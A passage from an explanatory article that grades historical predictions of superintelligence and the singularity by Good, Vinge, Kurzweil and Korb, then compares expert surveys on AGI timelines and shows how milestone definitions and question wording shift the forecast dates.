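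### Good made self-improvement part of the definition

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) combined general ability, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement in a single argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

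An ultraintelligent machine can, by Good's definition, design machines, but a machine doesn't need general ability to do AI research. Self-improvement could therefore begin long before any machine meets the definition, in which case a forecast of the ultraintelligent machine would put the start of self-improvement too late. The definition also doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, which depends in part on how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

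Good also thought that designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and he spent much of the paper on a theory of how groups of brain cells represent meaning. Language models became capable without a settled theory of that kind, so, as with Turing's sixty programmers, the route he described was a poor guide to the date.

Nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Good's forecast still scores much better than Simon's, because Good gave a probability only a little above one half. If "more probable than not" means 55%, his Brier score is 0.55² ≈ 0.30, while Simon's flat statement, read as a probability of 100%, scores 1 (lower is better). At the end of 2026, AI systems surpass everyone at some intellectual activities, such as chess, but not at all of them. They already do part of the work of AI research, the activity Good singled out, although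 he expected the complete ultraintelligent machine to begin it.

### Vinge joined waking up with becoming superhuman

At a NASA symposium in 1993, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the name "singularity" for the event. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

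Vinge listed four ways in which it might happen:

- Developers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- People become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman themselves.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human mind.

Any one of these would be enough, but the first two also combine superintelligence with some form of consciousness. This is an extra condition for a computer, though not for the last two, since people are already conscious. Vinge gave no separate argument that a computer would meet it. He seems to have seen consciousness and superintelligence as one event. He wrote that if progress in hardware stalled, nothing would ever "wake up" and there would be no intellectual runaway.

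Vinge based the date largely on the steady growth of computing power. At a 1992 workshop, most participants had accepted an estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought single brain cells might do so much computing that the machines of the day were ten billion times too weak. Even if the majority was right, a hardware trend can at best predict when computers will be powerful enough, and it is not evidence that such computers would feel anything. Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain.

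He also had little doubt that if people could build human-level machines, they could build superhuman ones soon after. He wondered what the world would be like a month or two, or even a day or two, after the runaway began. His date for superhuman intelligence is therefore roughly his date for general ability and self-improvement too.

The thirty years in the essay ended in 2023 without superhuman intelligence in Vinge's sense. His wider range runs until 2030, so that prediction could still come true. Whether a machine is awake is harder to judge, because researchers have no agreed test for it. If a superhuman computer appeared in 2029, people might never agree on whether it was the one Vinge described.

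### Kurzweil gave two dates, and bet on the first

The inventor Ray Kurzweil separated some of the milestones Vinge had combined. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029 but put the Singularity at 2045. He argued that exponential improvement in technology would let researchers reverse engineer the brain and build an AI that can pass as human, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. His sixteen-year gap is a large improvement on Vinge's month or two because it allows one forecast to be right and the other wrong.

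The later date has a weaker basis than the earlier one. Kurzweil chose the year in which he calculated that new computing hardware would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that it is unclear why a transformation should wait for that level. By his own account, much less computing power would already have produced remarkable machines in the early 2030s. The later date works better as an upper limit than as the date of a particular event.

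Kurzweil also connected conversation with consciousness. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that by 2029 machines would claim to be conscious and that people would largely accept these claims. The forecast could come true without settling whether any machine is sentient, because acceptance depends on what people believe, which a survey can measure.

Kurzweil's forecast about the Turing test is the easiest to check, because he bet on it. In 2002 he and Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the test by 2029. Under the terms in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the money goes to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins and to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor does. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

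The rules, which Kurzweil (2002) set out in *A wager on the Turing test*, are much stricter than those of any experiment described above. In each trial, three judges each interview a computer and three people by text message, for two hours per candidate. That adds up to 24 hours of interviews. The people, like the computer, may invent their life stories. The computer then has to meet two conditions:

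- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as those of two of the three people.

A committee with one member for each side and one neutral member chooses the judges and writes the detailed procedures.

The computer's chance of fooling the judges depends heavily on how much the longer interviews help them. Suppose each judge independently has a 59% chance of taking the computer for a human, which is GPT-5's rate in the fifteen-minute games. The computer would then have a 3 × 0.59² × 0.41 + 0.59³ ≈ 63% chance of fooling at least two of the three judges. If two hours of questions cut each judge's chance of error to 30%, that would fall to about 22%. These are rough estimates because the judges in the bet would assess four candidates instead of choosing between two, and the calculation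 leaves out the ranking. Kurzweil's side can also try more than once, since anyone on the committee can call for a test before 2029 if they can fund it.

Under the rules, a pass counts as a demonstration of human-level intelligence, which makes the bet a proxy threshold. It is a better proxy than a five-minute chat because judges have two hours to set long problems, return to earlier answers and check whether the candidate has learned anything. But a candidate could pass without providing any evidence about self-improvement or sentience.

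At the end of 2026 the bet was still open, with three years left. Kurzweil did not claim victory in 2014. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the chatbot Eugene Goostman lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims that a computer had passed. In October 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave him an 85% chance of winning, in response to Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Whatever the outcome, he was partly wrong about how computers would get there, because the language models that pass shorter tests did not come from reverse engineering the brain.

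### Korb thought that a genuine pass would be enough

In response to the publicity about the chatbot Eugene Goostman, Korb linked conversation to runaway self-improvement unusually explicitly. He wrote in The Conversation that passing a genuine Turing test would be "sufficient to launch the Technological Singularity", even though he dismissed Goostman's result and agreed with critics that the test doesn't check whether a machine can engage with the physical world.

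Korb argued that a machine that passes must be at least as intelligent as a normal human, that people could then put this general intelligence to work on improving itself, and that the improvements would build on each other, as Good had described. The experiments since 2025 cast doubt on the first claim, because models passed partly by making mistakes and seeming not to know things. The second claim also has a gap, because improving an AI system takes expert skill that a machine with the abilities of an average person would not have. Running thousands of fast copies might make up for some of the difference, but Korb didn't argue for this.

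The link also affected his dates. Korb called every date before 2029 "just silly" and doubted 2029 as well, because software improves slowly and modelling the brain would be a larger project than any ever attempted. He thought 500 years was a far more reasonable estimate for it, though he admitted that he might once have said the same about the internet. Machines passed the short versions of the test eleven years later without anyone modelling a brain. Korb had tied an easier task to a much harder one, which made it look centuries away. Simon's bundle had the opposite effect, making hard tasks look close because a few easy ones were done.

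He can reply that five or fifteen minutes with untrained judges isn't a genuine test, and his reaction to Eugene Goostman suggests that he would have said so in advance. But he didn't say how long a genuine test would last or who would judge it, so anyone who sees a machine pass and no singularity follow can conclude that the test wasn't genuine. The evidence from existing tests is against him. GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 without starting runaway self-improvement, and OpenAI soon replaced it with a newer model. AI systems do now help build their successors, but that work doesn't require them to pass for human.

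The table grades each part of the six predictions separately, as of the end of 2026.

| Prediction | Part | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Interrogators are right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Met about 25 years late |
| | People can say that machines think without expecting contradiction | 2000 | Not met; still disputed |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a person can | 1985 | Not met, though machines can do many of the tasks it covers |
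| Good, 1965 | A machine far surpasses people at every intellectual activity | 2000, more likely than not | Not met |
| | It designs better machines, leading to an intelligence explosion | After the first part | Not met; AI does part of AI research |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | Within 30 years; at the latest 2030 | Not met by 2023; open until 2030 |
| | The computer is "awake" | Same date | No agreed test |
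| | The human era ends | Shortly afterwards | Not met |
| Kurzweil, 1999–2005 | A computer passes a strict Turing test | 2029 | Open; models have passed shorter tests |
| | People largely accept that machines are conscious | 2029 | Open |
| | The Singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Korb, 2014 | A machine passes a genuine Turing test | Not before 2029, probably much later | Short tests passed in 2025; "genuine" left undefined |
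| | The pass is enough to launch the singularity | After the first part | Did not follow from the short tests |

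## What event have expert surveys asked about?

Simon, Good and Vinge each chose the event they predicted, but survey respondents can only say when they expect an event the organisers have chosen. The earliest organisers described that event very briefly. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) recounts that in 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take for computing to show "intelligence at adult human level", and most expected it to take at least 50 years.

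The organisers of a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop asked when machines would be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the answers. Only 23 of 123 people expected such machines within 50 years, while 50 said they would take longer and 50 said they would never exist. The organisers also asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, and 44 of 89 people expected that within 50 years. The two sets of answers are compatible, because understanding would come before the machine and thought is only one aspect of intelligence. But "every other aspect" makes the first question a joint threshold with no limit on the number of conditions, which may be why so many people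 answered "never".

### AGI-09 asked about four milestones separately

One of the smallest surveys did the most to separate the milestones. In March 2009, Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington DC. All but four of them were actively doing AI research. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, list the four events they asked about:

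- AI passes the Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human.
- AI solves problems as well as a third-grade pupil, who is about nine years old.
- AI does Nobel-quality scientific work.
- AI goes beyond the human level to superhuman intelligence.

According to Müller and Bostrom, the median dates were 2030 for third-grade ability, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. The participants agreed that superhuman AI would arrive last or at the same time as the others, so its median can't be earlier than 2045. Slashdot's *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?* reported that seven of the 21 participants expected Nobel-level AI within 20 years, and that five predicted superhuman intelligence would arrive with it. A single question about "human-level AI" would have hidden the gap of at least 15 years between the median dates for the first and last milestones.

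The participants disagreed about the order of the other three. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine has to hide its mental superiority to pass for a person. Another said a machine would need the same kinds of intelligence for both but would also have to fake human irrationality and emotion to pass the Turing test. A third expected the school exam to come first, since better language processing might be enough to pass it "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child". In that case, the exam would be a misleading proxy threshold.

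The order of the milestones surprised the organisers too. The medians for holding a conversation and for doing prize-winning research were only five years apart, though one might expect a machine to need much more time for the research, since people learn to converse long before they can do it. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) lists the order among the matters on which the experts strongly disagreed.

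Even a forecast of a single milestone is hard to grade if the milestone isn't clearly defined. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports a median date of 2020 for a 10% chance of a machine passing the Turing test, and 2075 for a 90% chance. Part of this range may come from differences in how participants understood the test. Some asked what kind of test was meant, and the organisers told them to assume a one-hour version, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute one by trickery. The others had to decide for themselves. Machines passed the five-minute test in 2025, about 15 years before the median date for a 50% chance, but Jones and Bergen list tests of an hour or more among those still to be done.

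The organisers merged the milestones again when they asked about risk. They asked for the probability of a bad outcome for humanity if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four participants put it above 60% in all three cases. But a participant who expected the Turing test to come after Nobel-level science was imagining a far more capable machine than someone who expected it to come before, so their probabilities referred to different dangers.

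With only 21 participants, replacing a few of them could have shifted any of these medians by years. AI Impacts also points out that people who attend a conference on building AGI are probably unusually optimistic about when it will arrive. The sample is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed in 2009, but it is better evidence that specialists who considered the milestones separately did not see them as one event.

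### Müller and Bostrom asked about most human professions

Later surveys mostly went back to asking about a single event. In 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom asked 35 people at another conference about "human-level machine intelligence" and got a median of 2050. This is later than the AGI-09 medians for the Turing test, third-grade ability and Nobel-quality science, as we would expect if people took "human-level" to require all three, but the samples are too small to rule out chance.

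In a survey in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked experts when a machine would be able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They called this high-level machine intelligence to avoid terms that people associated with particular groups or opinions, such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence". The AI Impacts surveys later used the same name for a much stricter event.

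Müller and Bostrom acknowledged afterwards that they should have explained "most". It could mean most of the professions that exist or the professions in which most people work. A machine that could do a few dozen very common jobs might meet the second definition but fall far short of the first. They also thought that a machine meeting their definition could very likely pass a classic Turing test. The question doesn't require this, since a very capable machine could still be recognizable as a machine in conversation.

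They received 170 answers from four groups, with a combined median of 2040 for a 50% chance. The largest group, 72 people from two AGI conferences, also gave 2040. The others were later:

- 2048 for participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI
- 2050 for members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence
- 2050 for 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers

These medians exclude anyone who answered "never". This made little difference to the date for a 50% chance, since only seven people gave that answer. But 28 people, or 16.5%, said there would never be a 90% chance, and the median of 2075 for that level covers only the other 142. If "never" counts as later than any date, the median for all 170 is at about the 60th percentile of the dates people gave, which is probably some years after 2075.

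Müller and Bostrom asked about superintelligence separately. They asked how likely it was that, once a machine could do most professions, a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Combining these with the survey's dates for the first machine puts the median date for superintelligence in the late 2060s, more than 25 years after the median for most professions. This estimate assumes that the probabilities change steadily between the years in the survey and that the wait doesn't depend on when the first machine arrives.

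Few of the respondents therefore shared Vinge's view that superhuman machines would follow human-level ones within months. The AGI conference group gave a 90% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level machines within 30 years, while the most-cited researchers gave 50%. Müller and Bostrom's summary, that experts expect this in less than 30 years, fits the first group much better than the second.

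Later writers have sometimes merged milestones that the survey kept separate. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues report this result, they describe superintelligence as a recursively self-improving version of the first machine. Müller and Bostrom's question did not specify how the machine would become so capable, so a respondent who expected human researchers and faster computers to produce superintelligence could have given a high probability without expecting any self-improvement.

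In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked 80 fellows of a leading AI association directly about superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". These answers are not necessarily more sceptical than Müller and Bostrom's median of 2040, because that date is for a machine that does most jobs as well as a typical person. A median in the late 2060s for superintelligence is also more than 25 years after 2016.

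### The same words produced dates 20 years apart

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) used Müller and Bostrom's definition with different respondents. The median forecast was 2061 among 200 authors from two AI conferences, 2065 among 101 robotics experts, and 2039 among 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing AI.

Walsh suspected that Müller and Bostrom's date was early because so many of their respondents worked on AGI. This can explain only part of the difference, because the most-cited researchers in their survey still gave 2050, eleven years earlier than the date from Walsh's AI authors. Survey design may explain some of the rest. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year up to 5000. Walsh offered six dates from 2025 to 2100, plus "after 2100" and "never", and estimated the medians from the answers. He also first asked respondents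 whether machines could soon take over each of 70 occupations, which may have reminded them how many kinds of work there are.

### The last tasks added 25 years

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about several versions of the event. In the summer of 2018 they surveyed people at three AI conferences and received 164 complete responses. They asked when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. They did not use "AGI" or any similar term. For 90% and 99%, they also distinguished between many specialised systems working together and one system with broad abilities.

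| Share of paid tasks | Many systems together | One broad system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years (2028) | not asked |
| 90% | 25 years (2043) | 32.5 years (about 2051) |
| 99% | 50 years (2068) | 50 years (2068) |

The same respondents gave a median date 25 years later when the event covered 99% of tasks instead of 90%. A later date is expected for the larger set, because the date of a joint threshold depends on the hardest tasks included. This comparison is stronger evidence than one between surveys, because the sample, the year and the rest of the wording stayed the same. However, respondents saw the percentages in ascending order, which may have encouraged them to leave a clear gap between their answers.

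Requiring a single system made less difference. It added seven and a half years at 90% and nothing at 99%, although it added about six years at 99% when Gruetzemacher and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves. The respondents seem to have thought that one system would be able to do everything at about the same time as many systems together could, but only at the very top of the scale.

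Fifteen of the 164 respondents gave at least one answer that the researchers counted as "never". All fifteen did so for 99% of tasks, but only five did so for 50%. A forecaster who expects a lot of automation can therefore seem to reject the idea entirely when asked only about a high threshold.

In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about a similar event, in which machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The median forecast was 2060, as reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

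### Why the medians do not form a trend

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 (2009) | 21 conference participants | Third-grade ability | 2030 |
| | | Turing test | 2040 |
| | | Nobel-quality science | 2045 |
| Müller and Bostrom (2012–13) | 170 people from four groups | Most human professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Walsh (2017) | 200 AI researchers | The same | 2061 |
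| | 101 robotics experts | The same | 2065 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2018) | 164 people at three AI conferences | 90% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 2043 |
| | | 99% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2019) | Machine-learning researchers | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |

Plotting these dates in order can suggest opposite trends. Between Walsh's survey and the next one, the expected date moved 18 years earlier if one uses 90% of tasks as the threshold, but seven years later if one uses 99%. The same people gave the 90% and 99% dates on the same day, so neither change shows that researchers had become more optimistic or pessimistic.

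The gap between the 2018 and 2019 surveys is harder to explain because both used a figure of about 90%, yet their medians are 17 years apart. Zhang and colleagues set a higher standard by using the median person paid to do a job, who would be a better translator or surgeon than a typical human. The respondents also differed. More than a quarter of the 2018 sample came from a conference on human-level AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that this group gave earlier dates than the rest. The published medians don't show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

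The surveys also combined different milestones. A machine could do the work of most professions, or 90% of tasks, and still be unable to do AI research, which employs very few people. Only AGI-09 asked about conversation by itself, and none of the forecast events requires a machine to feel anything. Readers who take 2040 or 2060 as the date of "the singularity" are adding conditions that the respondents did not consider.

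### What LEAP's panel means by AGI

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids one of these problems by repeatedly surveying largely the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, which started in June 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. It also includes 60 superforecasters and a sample of the US public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes how it works.

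In Wave 8, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the institute asked when AGI would exist. Its definition, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), is a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025.
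- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The event in the forecast also requires more than half of LEAP's panelists to agree that such a system exists. If the technology arrived in 2045 but the panelists took three years to reach that majority, the correct answer would be 2048.

This is a demanding joint threshold. "Every" occupation includes AI researchers, therapists and sales staff, so the definition combines general ability with much of the work of AI research and with jobs that consist largely of conversation. LEAP's definition requires a machine to outperform nine out of ten professionals at desk jobs but leaves out physical work, which Müller and Bostrom included, so its date is not an update of theirs.

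A footnote in the same article gives a different definition, the year when a commercial AI system first does better than "the top human performance" on nearly all work tasks that aren't physical. This definition is stricter about whom the system has to beat, but it sets no limit on cost, does not require success in every occupation and does not depend on the panel's agreement. The main text presents the forecasts as answers to the longer definition, so that is the better one to use.

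The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The article's heading gives the median forecast as AGI "will occur by 2050", leaving out the condition that the panel agrees before 2100.

The 2050 median applies only to futures in which AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5% of the conditional probability has accumulated. That is halfway between the 50th percentile (2050) and the 75th (2065), so a straight line between them gives an unconditional median of about 2057 or 2058.

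| Chance that the panel agrees AGI exists | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2039 | about 2042 |
| 50% | 2050 | about 2058 |
| 75% | 2065 | about 2091 |

Another reason the overall dates are approximate is that the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers, and the experts who doubted that AGI would arrive before 2100 may have been the same ones who gave late dates. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional median must also be later than their conditional one.

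### The dispute over a 23% chance of rapid progress

LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, had asked about a much broader bundle. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. The "rapid" description includes all of these abilities:

- AI researchers compress years of work into months, weeks or days.
- No freelance software engineer can outperform AI.
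- One AI agent writes a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, adapts it into a film and negotiates the contracts for both.
- Robots work in any home in the world, where they make the local hot drink, wash up by local custom and fix the plumbing.
- Driverless taxis are on average 99.9% safer than cars with human drivers.

Each ability has to be about as reliable as a human professional and cost no more than one. Requiring all of them would have made rapid progress an extremely strict joint threshold. Panelists instead chose which of the three descriptions best matched the world. Some abilities could therefore be missing, but panelists had no rule for weighing them. If AI did years of research in days but robots still couldn't fix a sink, one panelist might call it rapid progress and another moderate.

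The question asked experts what *percentage of LEAP panelists* would choose each scenario description at the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues first reported these answers as probabilities, with the average expert giving a 23% chance to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

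The blogger titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. In a version of titotal's example, a panelist sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. The panelist expects 85% of the panel to recognise rapid progress if it happens, and 20% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. The expected share choosing "rapid" is therefore 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%. Because LEAP scores answers by squared error, 35% is the panelist's best answer, although it is 12 percentage points higher than their estimate of the chance of rapid progress.

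The expected share equals the probability if a panelist expects everyone to choose correctly in 2030, since 0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0% = 23%. The original report was right for anyone who expected a unanimous panel and answered with the average share. But panels are seldom unanimous about something this vague, and few people would do the calculation in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question. Nobody knows how many others gave the probability of rapid progress instead, so the average probably mixes answers to different questions.

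The Forecasting Research Institute chose the unusual wording so that the forecasts could be scored. Experts may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, so a direct question might have no agreed answer, but the institute can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, also argued that the criticism did not affect the main findings, and titotal agreed that a problem with one question out of 18 did not invalidate the rest.

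By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The announcement now says the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but it can't give the probability that most readers want to know.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes and AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Someone who expected almost no progress could only choose "slow". One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers such cases, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. This is a fair defence of the question, but the first version of the report described the slow scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current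 levels", which would not lead a reader to expect new household robots.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a later survey, used nearly the same scenarios but asked for probabilities. The question was again which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best match. The average probability of rapid progress by 2030 was 14.0% among economists, 12.6% among superforecasters and 18.1% among the public. All three are below 23%, as one would expect if some of LEAP's panelists had allowed for colleagues who would choose "rapid" whatever happened, although the two surveys questioned different people.

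LEAP's AGI forecast also makes the original reading hard to believe. In Wave 8 the experts' answers implied a 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% chance of a system that excels at desk jobs by 2039. If they had earlier given rapid progress a 23% chance, they would have thought a world with that kind of ability and robot plumbers slightly more likely, even though it would have to arrive nine years sooner. The comparison is loose, because a world can match the rapid scenario best without having everything in it. But a loss of confidence doesn't explain the difference, since the experts had, if anything, raised their expectations of AI between the two waves.

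## Why do AI researchers give dates about 70 years apart for nearly the same event?

LEAP's panelists answered differently worded questions about different events, so it is hard to tell how much the wording affected their forecasts. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run something closer to a controlled experiment. In its surveys, it randomly assigns AI researchers to forecast when machines will be able to do either every task or every job better and more cheaply than people. In October 2023, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching the task milestone by 2047 and the job milestone by 2116.

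### How the 2023 survey worked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of researchers who had published in 2022 in one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could find in this group. About 18,500 had working email addresses, and 2,778 of them took part. Nearly all the questions repeated those from the surveys of 2016 and 2022.

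The question about tasks, or high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), had 1,714 respondents, and the one about jobs, or full automation of labor (FAOL), had 774. The organisers told both groups to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They also told them to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the answers should not depend on whether employers would use the machines.

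Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that the event would happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The survey team then fitted a curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The group's date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

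In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both fitting and averaging involve judgement calls. These affect the FAOL date more, because half of the respondents gave no probability for anything more than 50 years away. Suppose one of them gives FAOL a 40% chance within 50 years. An exponential curve through that point reaches 50% after 68 years. If the answer is 30% instead, it reaches 50% after 97 years. This ten-point difference, small for a guess about the 2070s, moves the 50% date by almost three decades.

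### The gap appeared in all three surveys

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap between the 50% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (352 people) | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 (738 people) | 2029 | 2060 | – | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 (2,778 people) | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

The dates are also in an odd order. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. But an exponential curve that passes almost exactly through both of the 2023 dates for FAOL gives it only about a 16% chance by 2047, about a third of the 50% chance the researchers gave HLMI by that year.

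The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether the researchers expected people to have machines that are better at everything and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". Probably few of them expected this. Each researcher answered only one of the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the dates. Similarly, each forecaster in Tversky and Kahneman's Istanbul experiment saw only one version of a question.

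Readers get very different impressions depending on which of the two dates they see. In 2022, AI Impacts led its summary, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, with the HLMI forecast and admitted that leaving out the FAOL answers biased this figure. When announcing the 2023 survey results, AI Impacts reported that the expected time to "human-level performance" had dropped by one to five decades. The range is so wide because it covers both questions, with the HLMI date moving 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48.

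These dates show what researchers believed in October 2023. AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024 and described advanced AI as "sooner than we thought" in the full title of its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

### The people who took part cannot explain the gap

Only 15% of the invited researchers took part, which critics consider low. In its *FAQ* (2025), AI Impacts replies that this is typical for such a large survey of specialists, and that a similar recent survey had a 4% response rate. Its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about risk would have less reason to volunteer. The organisers gave most questions to only some of the respondents, which is why many seem to have skipped questions, another complaint about the survey. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

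Some bias probably remains. People who had been undergraduates in Asia took part less often than average, and they expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. If they had taken part at the normal rate, the HLMI date would have been slightly earlier. But this kind of bias affects both dates, because the organisers randomly split one pool of respondents between the two questions. It could make both dates too early or too late without producing a 69-year gap.

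AI Impacts accepts the more serious criticism that experts' predictions are unreliable and often change with the wording of the question. Most respondents were also not specialists in the subject of the forecast, and only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI will become smarter than people. Respondents also seem to have underestimated how much they disagreed. Individual forecasts varied widely, but when the organisers asked 671 respondents how much their view of HLMI's timing differed from a typical AI researcher's, only 10% said "a lot".

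### Asking for probabilities instead of years doubled the wait

The format of the question also shifted the forecast by 17 years. Respondents who named a year for each probability gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2040, while those who gave a probability for each period reached 50% only in 2057.

Both formats concern the same event, so a person with consistent beliefs would give matching answers to both. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) explains that earlier forecasting research had found similar differences but did not clearly show which format is more accurate. The 2017 survey therefore combined the two with equal weight, and the later surveys did the same. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between quite different answers from two groups.

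The choice of format changed the HLMI date by 17 years, while the combined forecast changed by only 13 years between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The shift between 2022 and 2023 still seems real, because even the later of the two 2023 forecasts was three years closer than the combined 2022 forecast, which was 37 years away.

This result makes it more plausible that wording alone could produce much of the gap between HLMI and FAOL. If changing the format can double the expected wait for one event, changing "tasks" to "occupations" might too. But the effect would have to be even larger to account for the whole gap, because the wait for FAOL was 93 years, almost four times the 24 years for HLMI.

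### What the forecasts for single jobs reveal

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. If high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that people gave different dates because the questions described the event differently. But the questions also differed in ways that could lead even a consistent forecaster to give different dates. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest several reasons for the gap, including physical work, confusion between feasibility and adoption, and the preceding questions.

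The FAOL respondents first estimated when four jobs would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Their answers help test these explanations. Grace and colleagues published the 2016 answers grouped by where respondents had been undergraduates. The table shows how many years respondents thought it would take for each job to have a 50% chance of being automated.

| Milestone | Europe | North America | Asia |
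|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
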